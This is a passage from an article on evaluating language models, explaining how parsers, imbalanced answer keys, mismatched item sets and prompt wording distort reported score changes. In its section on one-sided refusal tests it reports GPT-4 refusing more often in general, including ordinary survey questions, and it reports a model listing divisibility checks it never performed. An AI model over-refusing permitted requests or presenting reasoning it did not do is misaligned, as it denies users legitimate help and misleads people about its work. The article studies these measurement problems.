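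If every unboxed answer was wrong, as the harness scored them, the model solved 51.0% of the problems before training and 85.8% after. If every unboxed answer was correct, it solved 95.1% before and 93.2% after. The share of unboxed answers that were correct could also differ between the two runs, so from the table alone, the true change could be anything from a loss of nine points to a gain of 42.

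Other results in the paper suggest a gain of a few points. Before training, the model already solved 72.9% of the problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. These are harder than most of the problems in MATH, so a model that can solve 73% of them should solve far more than 49% of MATH. After training it solved 74.4%, and four other sets of competition problems improved by between 1.3 and 5.1 points. (An earlier comparison had the AIME score rising by 40 points, because Raj and colleagues had started from the wrong version of the model.)

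At least one change in the paper was a real change in the model's behaviour, not a parsing error. On XQuAD-Indic, where the model has to copy the answer from a passage in an Indian language, the same training cut the F1 score from 36.5 to 17.2. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. Regrading to accept answers in full sentences barely changed the result. After the training, the model answered in English in 91.7% of cases, up from 8.7%, which is a serious change for users who don't read English.

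### False gains and false losses

With Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek models, the parser found answers but picked the wrong ones. The prompt asked for a final line reading "The answer is" and a letter, but the parser ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the output. A model that answered B and then explained why C and D were wrong would have been scored as answering D. The original models wrote more than the fine-tuned ones, so this rule lowered their scores more. On one set of questions, it gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, which disappeared once the parser read the requested line first. The parse rate would probably have looked fine, since an output that discusses the options nearly always mentions one.

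After that repair, missing answer lines still made one of the fine-tuned models look worse than it was. The model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, scored 83.3% on mathematics, against 92.9% for the original, but it left out the answer line in 18.2% of its outputs, against 3.3% for the original. Among outputs that had the line, the two scored almost the same, at 95.8% and 96.0%. Such differences can arise even by chance. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times and changed only the random seed, the three versions left out the line in 3%, 10% and 41% of outputs. The version that left it out most often scored almost eight points below the other two.

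Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) ran into the same problem in *CAVEWOMAN*, when they tested whether models stay accurate if told to answer in clipped language, which saves money. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, the instruction seemed to raise the accuracy of Google's Gemma-4-E4B from 36.5% to 71.9%. But the parse rate, the share of outputs from which the harness could read an answer, also rose from 49% to 88%. Unparsed outputs counted as wrong, so dividing the score by the parse rate gives the accuracy among parsed outputs, which rose only from 74% to 82%. The higher parse rate accounts for about 29 of the 35 points gained. The full-sentence answers may have been parsed less often because the harness limited them to 400 tokens, which could have cut some off before the final line.

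Adeyemi and colleagues report a gain only if the parser found an answer in at least 95% of the baseline outputs. In their study, 45 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and type of test fell below that threshold. The most extreme case was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. With a prompt that specified no format, the parser found an answer in 3.7% of outputs and the score was 1.0%. When told to reason step by step and end with a line starting with "Answer:", the same model scored 88.2%. Dividing the first score by its parse rate does not correct it, because the result is an accuracy of only 27%, so the few outputs that the parser could read were either unusual or misread.

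The 95% rule is sensible, but unparsed answers in the baseline can still create a false gain as large as their share of all outputs. A three-point gain over a baseline with a 95% parse rate could therefore be entirely false. An evaluator who reports a loss should apply the same rule to the later run, because unparsed answers there would lower the score.

### Found by the parser, rejected by the grader

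Even a parse rate of 100% leaves a second way to lose correct answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, ran 36 open models on 15 benchmarks and asked them to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. On mathematics, the parser failed on more than 60% of the outputs of Meta's Llama-3 70B and on about 20% of those of Qwen-3 32B. A large language model then judged every answer in full, and agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time on a sample. This made it possible to separate the points that each model lost to the parser from those it lost when the grader compared the extracted answer with the key:

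| Model and type of task | Lost in parsing | Lost in matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, mathematics | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 |

The larger Llama model lost almost six times as many points on mathematics as the smaller one and fell 13 places in the ranking of 36. Gemma followed the requested format perfectly on passages but still lost nearly 29 points, often because its answer contained more words than the reference answer.

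The Llama-3 70B figures are also relevant to the assumption behind the MATH calculation. The parser missed over 60% of the outputs, but this lowered the model's score by only 29 points, so fewer than half of the unparsed answers were correct. An evaluator therefore can't assume that unparsed answers are correct as often as parsed ones, or that they are all wrong.

### The Hugging Face leaderboard, 2023 to 2025

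Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a leaderboard on which thousands of models took the same tests. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower there on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face compared three public implementations of the test:

| Model | Most probable of the four letters | Letter the model writes | Most probable full answer |
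|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The leaderboard used the method in the last column, which compares the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C." followed by the text of option C. Falcon scored higher than LLaMA with that method, but LLaMA scored well above Falcon with the other two. The weakest model gained seven points, so the method did not simply lower all scores. Some prompts also had an extra "Question:" or "Choices:", so the way of reading the answer may not explain all of the difference in scores. The maintainers of the leaderboard's software later changed their implementation to match the original.

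Later that year the leaderboard added DROP, a reading test that involves counting, sorting and arithmetic. Most models got an F1 score below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* traced the low scores to two faults. The scoring code did not recognise a number if a line break followed it, so a correct "10" at the end of a line got no credit. The harness also stopped each output at the first full stop, which turned 12.25 into 12, and no model got any decimal answer right. Some of the better models also imitated the examples in the prompt by making up a new question after their answer, and the extra words lowered their F1.

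Cutting the saved outputs at the line break brought the scores back in line with other benchmarks. But rescoring could not recover digits that the model had never generated. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The full update of the leaderboard had already taken eight years of GPU time, so Hugging Face removed DROP instead.

In 2025 Hugging Face repaired the mathematics test on its Open LLM Leaderboard. The old parser looked for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct", which models were supposed to copy from five examples in the prompt. It missed the answer in "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars", and it failed on many intervals, matrices and percentages. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), a new parser and grader raised the average score of 3,751 models by 4.66 points, or 61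 of 1,324 problems. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in \boxed{}, almost tripled. Anyone who relied on the old leaderboard would have badly underestimated how good these Chinese models were at mathematics.

### How to check the parser

The parse rate should appear next to every score, separately for each model and run. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports parse failure rates for one of its experiments: 6.0% for Gemma-4-31B, 4.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 4.0% for Qwen3.5-4B. Failures at these rates could distort a comparison between the models by a few points, but they could not explain a 20-point gap.

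Next, someone has to read a sample of the unparsed outputs. Some will contain a clear answer in an unexpected form that the parser missed. Others will break off in the middle, probably because of a length limit, and in the rest the model may have refused or never reached an answer. Only outputs with a clear answer should get credit in a rescore.

Checking a small random sample of unboxed answers by hand can show roughly how much of a gain is real. In the MATH case, the model left about 2,240 of its 5,000 answers unboxed before training. If a reader checked 100 of these at random and found 80 correct, the corrected score would be 0.503 + 0.448 × 0.80, or 86%, with a margin of about 3.5 points either way, and nearly all of the apparent gain would disappear. If only ten were correct, the corrected score would be 55% and most of the gain would be real. A complete comparison would also need a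 sample of the 420 or so answers left unboxed after training.

Reading some parsed outputs also helps, because a parser that takes the last number or the last option usually extracts something, even when it isn't the model's answer. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked the parser by hand on 100 random outputs per model and found that it was correct on at least 98% for every model. Cases where the model refused to answer and the parser extracted nothing also counted as correct.

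The last step is to rescore both runs with a second parser of a different kind, such as a language model if the first used patterns. If a reported change persists under both, parsing probably didn't cause it. The second parser should process all outputs, including those the first could read. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used their own grading model only where the pattern search had failed, the share of multiple-choice answers marked correctly rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. When the model graded everything, the share was 97.7%.

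Rescoring takes little work if the evaluator has kept the complete outputs. If an output contains no clear answer, the evaluator can ask the model for one. Zheng and Hsu sent up to two follow-up requests for a single number, which raised the number of gradable tasks from 55 to 149 out of 153. Both models in a comparison need the same follow-up, because a follow-up gives a model another chance to work on the problem.

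### Score format-following separately

One objection is that ignoring the requested format is itself a failure, and may break software that depends on the model's output. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not distort measurements of knowledge or mathematical skill.

The simplest solution is to report both how often the model followed the format and how often its answer was right when a tolerant parser read it. The model trained by Raj and colleagues did get better at following instructions in general, rising from 66.4% to 82.8% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. A buyer would find it useful to know that such a model follows formats much better and may be slightly better at mathematics, but would not learn this from a 36-point gain on MATH. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured the two separately. Further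 training with reinforcement learning cut the share of outputs without the requested answer line from 24% to 2.5%, while the share stayed flat in a control run with random rewards. They describe this as fixing the format and make no claim about reasoning.

Keeping the numbers separate matters most when training rewards the format itself. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu critique several reinforcement learning papers, including one in which rewarding format alone reportedly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 MATH problems by 16.4 points. They argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least outscore the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add and also show it the expected format.

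Before counting an unparsed answer against a model, even on a separate format score, an evaluator should check that the prompt stated the required format. When Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.0% on CommonsenseQA, its prompt had not mentioned a format, so it broke no instruction. The 2023 GPT-4 study likewise rejected code because of the formatting marks around it.

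## Check the mix of right answers in the test set

Even when the parser reads every output correctly, a score can be misleading if most items have the same right answer. On a test where the answer is always "yes", a model that answers "yes" to everything gets 100%. Anyone with the answer key can find the class balance, which is the proportion of items with each right answer, by counting. In the 2023 test of GPT-4 on primes, every item had the same right answer.

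### GPT-4 and the 500 primes

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In one task they asked whether a number such as 17077 was prime, and told the model to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average response shrank from 821 characters to about four because the June version answered without writing out any reasoning.

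Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not accusing OpenAI of deliberately degrading GPT-4, though the study seemed to confirm many users' existing suspicion that the company was doing so to save money. His co-author Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say" whether either model was improving in general.

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so Narayanan and Kapoor gave the four models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They made each one by multiplying two primes and kept to the original range of 1,000 to 20,000. They left out any with a factor below 30 so that a model could not get the answer from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these composites prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 shifted the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that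 all four models were guessing and equally bad at the task.

They also pointed out that the March version, when asked about 19997, listed every prime up to 139 as a possible divisor and then said that none of them worked, without doing any division. Chen and colleagues later published a second response to the same question, in which the model wrote out a quotient for each prime. But for 4323, the model wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1441 "with a remainder", although 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323. Written-out steps are therefore weak evidence that the model actually tested the number.

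### A change of bias and a change of discrimination

Let s be the share of items whose right answer is "yes". Let h be the hit rate, the share of those items to which the model says "yes", and c the correct rejection rate, the share of the remaining items to which it says "no". Then

accuracy = s × h + (1 − s) × c

On a test with only primes, s is 1 and the accuracy is h. Because c has no effect, the score measures the model's tendency to say "yes" but not how it treats composites.

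A model's hit rate can fall for two reasons. Its bias may have changed, which means that it says "yes" less often to everything. Or its discrimination may have worsened, which means that it is less able to tell the two kinds of item apart. In this invented example, one later version has a different bias and the other has worse discrimination:

| Version | Hit rate h | Correct rejection rate c | Score, all items "yes" | Score, 10% "yes" | Score, 50% "yes" |
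|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% | 90% | 72% | 80% |
| Says "yes" less often | 70% | 90% | 70% | 88% | 80% |
| Discriminates less well | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When the right answer to every item is "yes", both later versions seem to have lost 20 points. When it is "yes" for only 10% of items, the version that says "yes" less often seems to have gained 16 points. That version gets the same score as the original only on the evenly mixed test.

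The usual remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of h and c. It equals the score on an evenly mixed test. An evaluator can calculate it for any mix that includes both kinds of item. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Balanced accuracy does not entirely remove the effect of bias. In signal detection theory, the standard account of yes-or-no decisions, a judge forms a noisy impression of each item and says "yes" if the impression is strong enough. If the original version in the table became biased enough toward "yes" to get 99% of the "yes" items right, its correct rejection rate would fall to about 30% and its balanced accuracy to 65%, with no change in discrimination. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, an evaluator can learn more by getting the model's probability of "yes" for each item and counting how often a "yes" item gets a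 higher probability than a "no" item. A shift in bias doesn't affect that count if the order of the items stays the same.

### What the revised study answers

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their test. On the 1,000 numbers together, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Half of the numbers were prime, so the correct rejection rate is twice the accuracy minus the hit rate. With the hit rates from the original test, that gives:

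| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes recognised (h) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites recognised (c) | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Share of all numbers called prime | 63.6% | 1.3% |

The revision answers the objection that the test was one-sided. An apparent fall of 33 points remains, down from 95, and the March version clearly did better than guessing on these numbers.

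That seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that the March version called nearly every number prime. The likely explanation is that the two sets of composites differed in difficulty. The revised paper's examples include 16450 and 9175, whose last digits show that they aren't prime. If Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the same range, about two thirds would end in an even digit or a 5, and only about 5% would be as hard as Narayanan and Kapoor's. A model that rejected numbers by their last digit and called everything else prime would score 100% on the primes and 67% on the composites, for an average of just under 84%. The March version scored 84.0%. The match doesn't prove that the model used this rule, but a model could get that score with very little mathematics.

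The revision does not show whether the June version had lost an ability. The June version answered "no" to almost everything, which is little reason to conclude that it could no longer classify even numbers above 2 as composite. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step.

A second task in the revised paper makes that change look decisive. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) The answer is a count, so a preference for "yes" or "no" cannot affect it. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 83.6% in the March version to 35.2% in the June version, and its average response shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. Without the instruction to reason, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%, so the instruction had added 56.6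 points in March and only 3.2 in June. Since the two versions were about equally good at answering directly, the fall came from the June version's failure to reason when told to.

The mix of right answers may also partly explain the 35.2%. The June version nearly always answered 0 or 1. Roughly one number in seven is happy and each interval held about eight numbers, so 1 is a common right answer. A model that always answered 1 could get about a third of the items right.

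### The code task

The other alarming result in 2023 was a drop in GPT-4's programming score. Chen and colleagues sent its answers to 50 easy problems straight to the automatic judge on LeetCode, a programming practice website. The judge accepted 52% of the March version's answers and 10% of the June version's. The prompt had asked for "the code only", but the June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the programs fail.

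Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study checked whether the code ran and not whether it was correct. Strictly speaking, LeetCode's judge tested both, but a correct program inside formatting marks failed just like a wrong one. The revised paper gives the acceptance rates after removing everything that was not code:

| Model | March, as written | June, as written | March, code only | June, code only |
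|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's 42-point loss becomes an 18-point gain, as the number of solved problems rises from 26 to 35. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the improvement but still call the formatting change problematic, and it was a problem for anyone whose software ran the output directly.

The same kind of fault made the June version look much better on another task. An agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia matched the reference answer in 1.2% of cases with the March version and 37.8% with the June version. In the example Chen and colleagues give, the March version found the right answer, but the agent's software could not read it because it was in the wrong format.

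### One-sided tests of refusal and other behaviour

The study's safety result has the same weakness as its prime-number result. The test used 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. But the set contained no harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The June version had also stopped answering ordinary survey questions about its opinions, so part of the drop may have come from the model refusing more often in general.

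Anthropic advises evaluators to test both the cases where a behaviour should occur and the cases where it shouldn't. It learned this while building tests for web search in its chatbot. If a test only checks that the model searches when it should, developers trying to raise the score may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

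### Finding vulnerabilities in software

Class balance matters a great deal in computer security, where a model has to find a few dangerous pieces of code among many safe ones. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) reports that PrimeVul, a benchmark from 2024, contains 6,968 functions with a known vulnerability and 228,800 benign ones. A model that called every function benign would be right 97% of the time without finding a single vulnerability.

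PrimeVul also has a subset of pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and the same function after its developers fixed it. The two versions are often almost identical, so a model can't do well by noticing that code looks risky in general. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, counts the pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly, calls both vulnerable or calls both benign. The remaining possibility is that it gets both wrong. If C is the share of pairs with both labels correct and W the share with both wrong, then

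balanced accuracy = (1 + C − W) / 2

Tossing a coin for each function would get both functions right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. A model that called every function vulnerable would also have a balanced accuracy of 50%, but it would get no pair fully right.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul and reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on these pairs, even though GPT-3.5 had received extra training on the benchmark's own vulnerabilities. Both models are now long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do, but the pairs are still a good test design.

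Balanced accuracy can still overstate how useful a tool is. Suppose a model catches 90% of vulnerable functions and clears 90% of benign ones, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. On the full PrimeVul set it would raise about 6,270 correct alarms and 22,880 false ones, so nearly four in five of its warnings would be wrong. An even mix or pairs should be used to test whether a model can recognise vulnerabilities, but estimating how much work its reports will create requires the proportions of real code.

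### The dispute over small models and Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Its main example was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One function copied data from the network into a 128-byte space in memory without checking whether it fit, which let an attacker take over the machine.

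AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, disputed how exceptional this was. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving the vulnerable function and some context to eight small or cheap models. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Fort states that this is an upper bound on how well the models would do when searching a whole program, because he had already picked out the right function. Commentators who cited the result often left out this caveat.

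Every copy of the FreeBSD function in this test was vulnerable, so the eight out of eight is a hit rate and doesn't measure false alarms. Chase Brower, an X user, gave one of the models the patched function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a "very fair test" and ran six of the models three times each on both versions. They flagged the vulnerable code in all 18 runs and the patched code in 12 of 18, for a balanced accuracy of 67%. Only OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The models most often justified the false alarms by arguing that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length, which is impossible because the program stores the length as an unsigned number.

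Fort's original post included one harmless piece of code, a short program that looks open to attack but isn't. He tried it on more than 25 models, and several small ones did better than much larger ones. But a test with only one harmless item is also one-sided, because a model that called everything safe would pass. GPT-OSS-20b got this item right but raised a false alarm on the patched FreeBSD function in all three runs, while GPT-OSS-120b did the reverse.

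In his reply, Fort argued that the false alarms are the reason why the software around a model matters more than the model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, in *System Over Model*, he presented a scanner that gives a model one whole file at a time and then makes it review its own findings over several rounds. Six models, three of them new to the comparison, now flagged the vulnerable file in 13 of 18 runs and cleared the patched one in 17 of 18. Three models took part in both tests:

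| Test | Vulnerable code flagged | Patched code cleared | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated function | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 78% |
| Whole file, with review rounds | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 78% |

With the scanner, these three models raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the real flaws, and their total stayed at 14 correct answers out of 18. On these numbers alone, the change looks like a shift in bias. The second task was harder because the models had to find the flaw among 1,653 lines, so the same total may still reflect some benefit from the scanner. But a run on the patched file counted as correct if the model didn't report this particular flaw, even if it wrongly reported others. Nine runs per cell is also very few.

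Those other reports are the main problem. *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent test by clearbluejar, found that four of five local model setups could tell the vulnerable function from the patched one. But when the same scanner checked about 50 FreeBSD files using Google's Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings survived its review and only one was a real defect. That defect was not the famous flaw, which the model had dismissed early on. The miss was bad luck, since the model found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of that file. The false alarms persisted until clearbluejar added a step that checked whether an attacker could reach the code, which cut the 30 findings to five.

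Semgrep, which also sells code scanners, ran a stricter test in *Needles and haystacks*, giving five models a plain instruction to find the vulnerability in a file. According to the LessWrong essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, none of them found the FreeBSD flaw or a subtler one in OpenBSD, another operating system. The essay, whose author has worked as a penetration tester, also points out that AISLE's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw told the models which part of the code's behaviour to consider. Even with that hint, only one of the eight models fully worked out the flaw. Results without such help vary, though. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in tests by another company, Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

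None of these tests included Mythos, so they can't settle whether small models match it. They show that small models can recognise the FreeBSD flaw when given the right code, and that most of them would still report it after it had been fixed. A direct comparison would run Mythos and the small models in the same scaffold, on the same mix of vulnerable and patched files.

AISLE has since relied more on discoveries that software maintainers have confirmed. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, Fort writes that AISLE's full system found six vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, after Mythos had scanned it and found one. This is better evidence than tests on isolated functions, because the maintainers reject false alarms. However, it compares AISLE's whole product with one scan by Mythos and provides little evidence about small models on their own. The essay also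 cites Firefox, whose developers credited Mythos with finding 271 of the 423 security bugs they fixed in April 2026.

Even for Mythos, the rate of false alarms depends on which findings are counted. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos's report described about twenty bugs with "barely any false positives". Fort counts three false positives and one confirmed vulnerability, apparently including only the findings that Mythos presented as security flaws.

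### Runs on different items

A related mistake is to compare two runs that used different items. In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark called BridgeBench, announced on X that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", because its accuracy on a hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Paul Calcraft, who pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the model's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from a single made-up statement.

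The BridgeBench scores aren't evidence that the model became worse, but it may still have become worse for some users. Okoth notes that Anthropic had changed the default reasoning effort to medium, and comparing settings would reveal that kind of change.

The mix of easy and hard items affects the score in the same way as the mix of "yes" and "no" items. A model that solves 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones scores 65% on an even mix and 50% if four fifths of the items are hard. The evaluator should therefore first compare scores on the items that both test sets share. If there are too few of these, the evaluator should run the older version of the model on the new set or, if that version is unavailable, compare scores within each level of difficulty.

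When an evaluator repairs a one-sided test by adding items of the missing kind, a model can score well with a shortcut if the new items are much easier than the old ones. GPT-4 may have done this with numbers that end in an even digit or a 5. Patched functions avoid the problem because they look almost exactly like the vulnerable ones. Before running any model, it helps to calculate the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. That score was 100% for the original set of primes and 97% for the full PrimeVul set, so a model could reach it on either set without knowing anything about the subject.

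## Repeat the test with different prompts

The checks so far need only documentation, saved outputs and the answer key. If they don't explain a reported change, the next step is to run both models again with several prompts, because a score from a single prompt depends partly on how well that prompt suits the model.

### Why one prompt can help one model and handicap another

A language model continues the text it receives, and small features of that text affect what comes next. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how long to reason and how to present its answer. If most of them have the answer B, the model may choose B more often. Some models favour the first option in a list, so they do better when the right answer comes first. An extra space can affect the output because it changes how the software splits the text into tokens. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025)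 lists the format, the wording of the answers, and the choice and order of examples among the known influences. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) says the mechanism behind them remains poorly understood.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, made several models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." The models could not run code, so they had to predict what their programs would print. The sentence had opposite effects on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH:

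| Model | Usual prompt | With the Python sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |

The Qwen mathematics model led the general-purpose Qwen model by 8 points with the usual prompt and by 42 with the Python sentence. Both models wrote code in most of their answers even without that sentence. The mathematics model was right in 61% of its answers with code and 35% of those without, while the general model was right in 40% with code and 62% without. The Python sentence therefore pushed the mathematics model towards its better method and the general model towards its worse one.

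A comparison can be unfair even when both models get the same prompt. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) found that models trained to follow instructions score lower when the evaluator leaves out the chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message. Some models without that training may score higher when the template is left out.

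### Compare two models over a set of prompts

The spread is the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores across a set of prompts that ask for the same thing. In this invented example, an evaluator tests an old and a new model with the same five prompts:

| Prompt | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 71% | +9 |
| 2 | 70% | 69% | −1 |
| 3 | 66% | 72% | +6 |
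| 4 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| 5 | 69% | 68% | −1 |
| Average | 65% | 70% | +5 |

Someone who used only prompt 4 would report a 12-point gain, while someone who used only prompt 2 would report a small loss. Scores vary across prompts by 12 points for the old model and 4 for the new one. The models' best scores, 70% and 72%, are only two points apart, so most of the improvement comes from the new model doing better with unhelpful prompts. That helps users who write their own prompts, but it is weak evidence of greater capability.

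The evaluator should also work out how uncertain the average is. The five differences have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, which gives a standard error of 5.9 / √5, or 2.6, and a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +12. Five prompts are too few to rule out that the models do equally well on average. With 20 prompts and the same variation, the margin would shrink from 7.3 points to 2.7. (This treats the prompts as a random sample of those that people might use, and ignores the uncertainty from the choice of items.)

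### How large the spread is

Early studies found that a model's score could depend heavily on the prompt. Sclar and colleagues' FormatSpread study changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points for one model. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions in a study of 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test cases, and found that the wording changed both the models' scores and their ranking. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews both studies, also cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt and 55% with its best. The standard deviation across prompts was slightly larger for this model than for the smallest in its family, so increasing model size alone had not solved the problem.

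These models are now several generations old. In Epoch AI's test of the newer gpt-oss, changing the prompt and temperature made about as much difference as repeating a run. Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompts each in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). When a language model marked the answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the standard deviation across prompts was about one point or less for six of the models and two points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

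Other recent work still finds large effects. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to choose 20 genes from the same table of experimental results under two similar prompts. The two lists were almost identical for some models but hardly overlapped for others, even though repeating either prompt gave stable lists. Strict grading cannot explain the difference, because the study compared the lists directly. But the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been right to choose different genes. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which even strong open models did substantially worse under their least favourable prompts.

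On questions with short, clear answers, the spread in scores across prompts is now often small if the grader is tolerant. It is unclear how much of that improvement comes from the models. The newest models Hua and colleagues tested date from early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Is the model sensitive, or the grader?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the spread in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. A new prompt can make a model word a correct answer differently, and a grader that expects the old wording then marks it wrong. Google's Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts. When a language model judged its answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which must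 be an error, since 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can span at most 2.4 points.)

The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across prompts. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings from different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. On GPQA-Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the choice of prompt still often changed the order.

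The multiple-choice experiments changed both how the models answered and how the answers were graded, which weakens the argument. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge graded written answers. Some of the extra stability may come from letting a model write its answer, not from better grading. The mathematics test is a cleaner comparison because both methods graded written answers. In that test, a parser that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings almost as steady as the judge's, with correlations of 0.959 for the parser and 0.965 for the judge. This supports the claim that a well-built grader removes much of the spread, whether it uses rules or a language model.

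A model's total score can also stay stable while its marks on individual questions change from prompt to prompt. Human reviewers marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 prompts. Overall, 73% of the questions got the same mark under every prompt, but on GPQA-Diamond only 52% did. The changes on the other questions largely cancelled out in the total. Testing a claim that a new model can solve one particular problem therefore requires more prompts than testing a claim about its average score.

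An evaluator can separate the two causes by saving the outputs from every prompt and marking them all with both the original grader and a tolerant one. Any spread between prompts that disappears under the tolerant grader came from the scoring. Some of the remaining spread will be random, so the evaluator should also repeat one prompt several times. If the standard deviation is 3 points across prompts and 2 points across repeated runs, the prompts account for √(3² − 2²), or about 2.2 points.

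An evaluation with an improved prompt still needs a better grader. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored the outputs of four small models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests in other subjects, the average gain was 22.5 points with parsers taken from public code, but only 4.0 with a single parser that read answers both inside and outside a box. The difference in format accounted for 86% of the reported gain with a plain prompt, and still 79% when the prompt asked for a box. Format accounted for almost none of the gain in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model trained with another method.

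### Weak baselines in reinforcement learning

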